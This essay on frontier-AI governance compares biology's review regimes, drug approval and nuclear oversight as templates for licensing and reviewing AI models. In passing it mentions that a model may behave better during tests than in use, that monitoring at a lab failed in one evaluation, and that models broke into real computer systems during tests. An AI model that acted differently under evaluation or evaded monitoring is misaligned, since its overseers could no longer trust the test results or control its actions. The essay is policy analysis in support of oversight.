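An IRB expects a study to have a fixed plan and end point. A frontier model has neither, and other people can change it after the review is finished. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) see this as one of the main difficulties in approving frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so regulators can combine results from thousands of patients. But a customer can train a model further or connect it to new software tools, and either change may alter the risk enough that the original test results no longer apply.

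However, biology's units of review were not always so clearly defined. The US health department reviewed NIH's whole network of influenza centers as one project, and nobody could foresee every use of the bird flu papers. IRBs keep their task manageable partly by ignoring the long-range effects of the knowledge research produces, but AI reviewers who ignored a model's later uses would miss most of the danger.

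AI lacks the small, stable unit that an IRB reviews, but reviewers could use others. One is the training run, which has a beginning and an end even if the model's uses do not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends regulating the company, because model-building techniques change too fast for rules about models to keep up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes four kinds of trigger for oversight, based on the developer's size or the model's cost, abilities or effects, such as how many businesses use it. A company is easy to identify and has officers who can answer for it, but reviewing its general practices does not show whether a particular model is safe.

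### Public grants and private capital

NIH's power over academic biologists came from its grants, which AI labs do not need. If control over grants had been the only power biology's reviewers ever held, this difference would nearly defeat the analogy.

Some rules in biology apply whether or not a laboratory receives government funding. British embryo law binds everyone, and the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, bound everyone within the city. The US Federal Select Agent Program licenses laboratories that possess, use or transfer more than 80 dangerous pathogens and toxins. With some exemptions, it covers private laboratories as well as those with federal grants.

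*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines this program as a possible model for AI. It reports that the program suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 through 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. Between 2014 and 2021, the program received 113 requests to perform experiments that might be restricted. Twenty met the definition, and officials refused eight of those. Few other biological regimes have such clear evidence of refusals, although the figures don't show whether anyone later did the refused work elsewhere.

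The program at first regulated only transfers of these agents, and the government extended it to possession after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001. Legislators may likewise wait for a disaster before they require licenses for frontier AI.

In some ways AI labs would be easier to oversee than biologists. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats computing power as a natural enforcement point, because advanced AI needs so much of it while algorithms and data are easy to copy. A virologist can rent a small laboratory without attracting attention, but training a frontier model takes a large data center whose construction, chip purchases and electricity use are visible. Carpenter and Ezell think that companies providing computing power could detect training runs that developers had not reported. They also note that drug companies earn more from new products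 than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next drug. AI labs release models often and would have the same incentive.

The threat of lawsuits could also affect AI labs, however they raise their money. Grace describes a talk by law professor Roger Dworkin on the last night at Asilomar about scientists' potential liability if their experiments hurt someone. It frightened the participants and helped push them to agree on recommendations the next day.

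It is still unclear what happens when a lab trains its models abroad, and regulators cannot tell what a data center's chips are doing just by seeing the building. But competition between countries does not always weaken regulation. According to Carpenter and Ezell, European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but later moved toward the American standard.

### Hazards that are hard to measure in advance

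Drug regulators have a good idea of what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, so scientists have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its frequency from a trial. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. Carpenter and Ezell consider this gap perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving frontier models, along with the difficulty of enforcing the rules. They compare tests of AI models to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. People tend to test for the disasters they have already imagined, and a model may also behave better during a test than in use.

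Biology's reviewers often had no good measurements either. NIH's first recombinant DNA committee had to guess. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that in 2010 the National Research Council examined whether officials could predict from a microbe's genome how dangerous it would be, and concluded that predictions certain enough for regulation were many decades away. AI testers can at least run a finished model thousands of times in a simulated environment, whereas nobody can ethically release a virus to see whether it causes a pandemic.

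Review can begin before anyone has measured the hazard, but it may not prevent a disaster. The recombinant DNA rules may have looked successful mainly because the hazard turned out to be small. Grace imagines dangerous microbes escaping from laboratories about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an escape. The precautions prevent half the harm if the microbes cause stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they only delay its end by about a month. Similarly, a reviewer that catches half of all dangerous AI models would be valuable if each model could do only limited damage, but nearly useless if a single one could do irreversible harm to everyone.

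Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest slowing or pausing AI development when there is too little evidence to judge the risk, and using several independent safeguards so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. Biologists took both precautions with recombinant DNA.

### After approval

An AI model that fails review can still be stolen and used, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a lab should need approval before a large training run, or even to operate the data center that stores the model. Approval at release is also much less effective if the lab publishes the model's files, because anyone can then remove the safeguards that the reviewer examined.

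Containment has never been perfect in biology. According to Grace, the weakened bacteria of the 1970s were hardier than their designers believed. Some biologists now want engineered organisms to leave the laboratory. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reports that researchers envision engineered bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks. John Marken, a Caltech researcher, says this contradicts the assumption fifty years ago that recombinant DNA would stay inside a laboratory.

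An AI model that a lab runs on its own computers is easier to control than an escaped microbe. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could switch off access for everyone. A lab can also record what each user asks and what the model does, whereas a biologist's notebook contains only what the biologist chose to write down. These records help only if someone independent can read them and the monitoring works. METR's test at OpenAI showed that monitoring is not guaranteed to work.

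The lab loses these advantages once someone else has the files. A model offered only as a service therefore meets this condition better than most biological materials, while a published or stolen model meets it worse. Reviewers would have good reason to set a higher standard for publishing a model's files than for offering it as a service.

### Experts with something to gain

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the labs that build them. The federal government has far more experience supervising banks than supervising AI. Carpenter and Ezell note that government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners as of 2022, and AI oversight has no comparable workforce.

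But independent experts were scarce in biology too. Several members of NIH's first recombinant DNA committee did the kind of research they regulated. Grace found that Paul Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, another of Asilomar's organizers, had all noticed scientists insisting their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose warning led Berg to pause his experiment, said he would probably have explained away the danger if his own work had been at stake.

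The committee still wrote strict rules, so strict rules did not require reviewers without a stake in the research. Such reviewers matter more for whether the rules restrict the right things. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than the particular rules it produced. AI regulators could copy the graded safeguards without having scientists with a stake in the research design them.

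The select agent program is a better model for staffing, because it employs its own inspectors and does not appear to delegate inspections to private auditors. Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that most of these inspectors know enough to do the job, although they can fall behind the latest research and need more training. Their evidence includes interviews with only three people, all former officials of the CDC, which helps run the program. They also warn that an AI regulator might have more trouble hiring. But it would have to supervise only a handful of leading labs, rather than thousands of banks.

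### Four models in seven weeks

Biologists can plan around a slow review if their research is slower still. Anderson-Samways and Acharya heard that one researcher expected to wait about a year to register with the select agent program. Such a delay may hold back urgent work on vaccines, but a dangerous pathogen will probably still be worth studying a year later, whereas a frontier model may be out of date by then.

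*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model on November 18. It was the company's fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one model every 12 days. The average number of models under review equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. At Google's rate, about seven of its models would be under review at once if each review took 90 days, and two or three if each took 30.

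The exact figures depend on how the seven weeks are counted. If they ran from the first release to the fourth, the three gaps averaged about 16 days. At that pace, a 90-day review would have five or six models pending at once, and a 30-day review about two. Google may not keep up this pace all year.

Having seven models under review would not by itself reduce the number that Google releases. If the reviewer had enough staff to examine them at the same time, each model would come out 90 days later, but a new one would still appear every 12 days. If the reviewer could examine only one at a time, it would finish about four reviews a year while Google submitted about thirty models.

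A longer review before release would also widen the gap between what the public and the lab's own staff could use, unless the rules covered internal deployment.

### Reviewing families or training plans

Reviewers could save time by treating closely related models as a family. Gemini 4 Neon scored only one point higher than the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's overall index. A reviewer who had already examined Carbon thoroughly could test only what had changed. If all four Google models belonged to one family, the reviewer would do one long review and three short ones.

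Models with similar overall scores can differ more widely in specific abilities and in cost. At the same effort setting, Neon scored five points higher than Carbon on a test of visual reasoning. It also matched Carbon's overall score at less than half the standard price per task, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make more than twice as many attempts at the same overall level of capability. Reviewers would have to check specific dangerous abilities and costs as well as the overall score.

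A reviewer that relies on an earlier approval has to examine most closely what the developer has added since. American regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a new version of an older airliner, and two of the planes crashed after a flight-control system new to the 737 repeatedly pushed their noses down.

Reviewers could also approve a training plan before work starts, as biology's reviewers do. The plan would describe the abilities the lab expected and the safeguards it would use. If a model stayed within the forecast, the lab could release it after a short check. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling laws, which relate the resources used in a model's initial training to its performance, can roughly predict how capable it will be. But it warns that rules based on initial training can fail to cover improvements from other sources.

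The plan would therefore have to cover later training too, and specify which results would send the lab back to the reviewer. NIH tried something similar when it told EcoHealth Alliance's researchers to stop if a hybrid virus grew too fast, but it depended on them to report the result. A reviewer overseeing an AI lab could read test results directly from the lab's computers, if the law gave it access. This would suit fast development better than a new 90-day review of every model, and would let the reviewer act before the lab started using a dangerous model internally.

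### How closely Asilomar resembles preparation for AI

In a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace examined whether Asilomar shared six features that make preparation for AI look unlikely to succeed: the risk is new, it is complicated to predict, few eminent scientists worry about it, precautions are useful only if the danger is real, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and people must act at least 15 years before the danger arrives.

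The effort to make recombinant DNA research safe in the 1970s was only partly comparable to work on AI risk in 2015. Like AI, recombinant DNA posed a fairly new and complicated risk, and scientists could not safely learn by letting dangerous microbes escape. Most of the precautions would have been wasted if there was no danger, though better laboratory practice was useful anyway. But eminent biologists led the effort, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could already perform, rather than dangers that were decades away.

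Both of these differences have narrowed since 2015, so Asilomar is now a closer match for AI in these respects. Leading figures at AI labs signed the July 2026 letter on pacing development, and models have broken into real computer systems during tests.

Berg told Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved, but in frontier AI those interests are already involved.

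### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Drug regulation is in one way a better comparison than biological research, because the FDA has authority over private companies that want to sell a product. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the FDA's power to refuse a drug and its power to require tests reinforce each other. A company that needs approval has to run the trials the agency wants, and run them as the agency specifies. A reviewer that could only ask for tests would have less influence over how carefully an AI lab ran them.

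The United States built this system in stages. A 1906 law let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies had to prove that their drugs worked only after 1962. Testing methods improved over the same period. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet but could develop as regulators learn from lighter rules how to write stricter ones. They also recognize that this approach could fail, because society might not recover from the first catastrophe it was supposed to learn from.

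Even the FDA has trouble overseeing drugs once they are on the market. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. Drug approval is also a poor guide to the risk from a model that a lab uses but never sells.

Nuclear power is a better comparison for that risk. A reactor can endanger its neighbors even if no one buys its electricity, so regulators have to watch it while it runs. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed would require AI developers to show, as in nuclear safety, that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. Others want a single outside regulator that follows a system through development, testing and use. Researchers have also looked to aviation and nuclear power for ways to report and investigate accidents and near misses, which could help AI reviewers learn faster than from isolated company reports.

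But engineers can estimate the risks of aircraft and reactors reliably because they have decades of operating experience and understand the physics of most failures. No AI lab can yet estimate as reliably the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. A rule requiring proof that the chance is below one in a million would either stop every frontier model or encourage labs to produce numbers that nobody should believe. The nuclear comparison also fails when a lab publishes a model's files, because anyone who has them can make copies, while a country that wants a bomb has to obtain uranium or plutonium.

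Hatz argues that comparing AI with a very different technology can still be useful, because finding out why a successful policy would fail for AI is informative. On that view, regulators need not choose a single industry to copy. Drug regulation is the best guide to deciding whether a company may release a model, and nuclear regulation is the best guide to supervising a model that is already running inside a lab. Biology is most useful before training begins, when a reviewer has to set safeguards for a model that does not exist yet.
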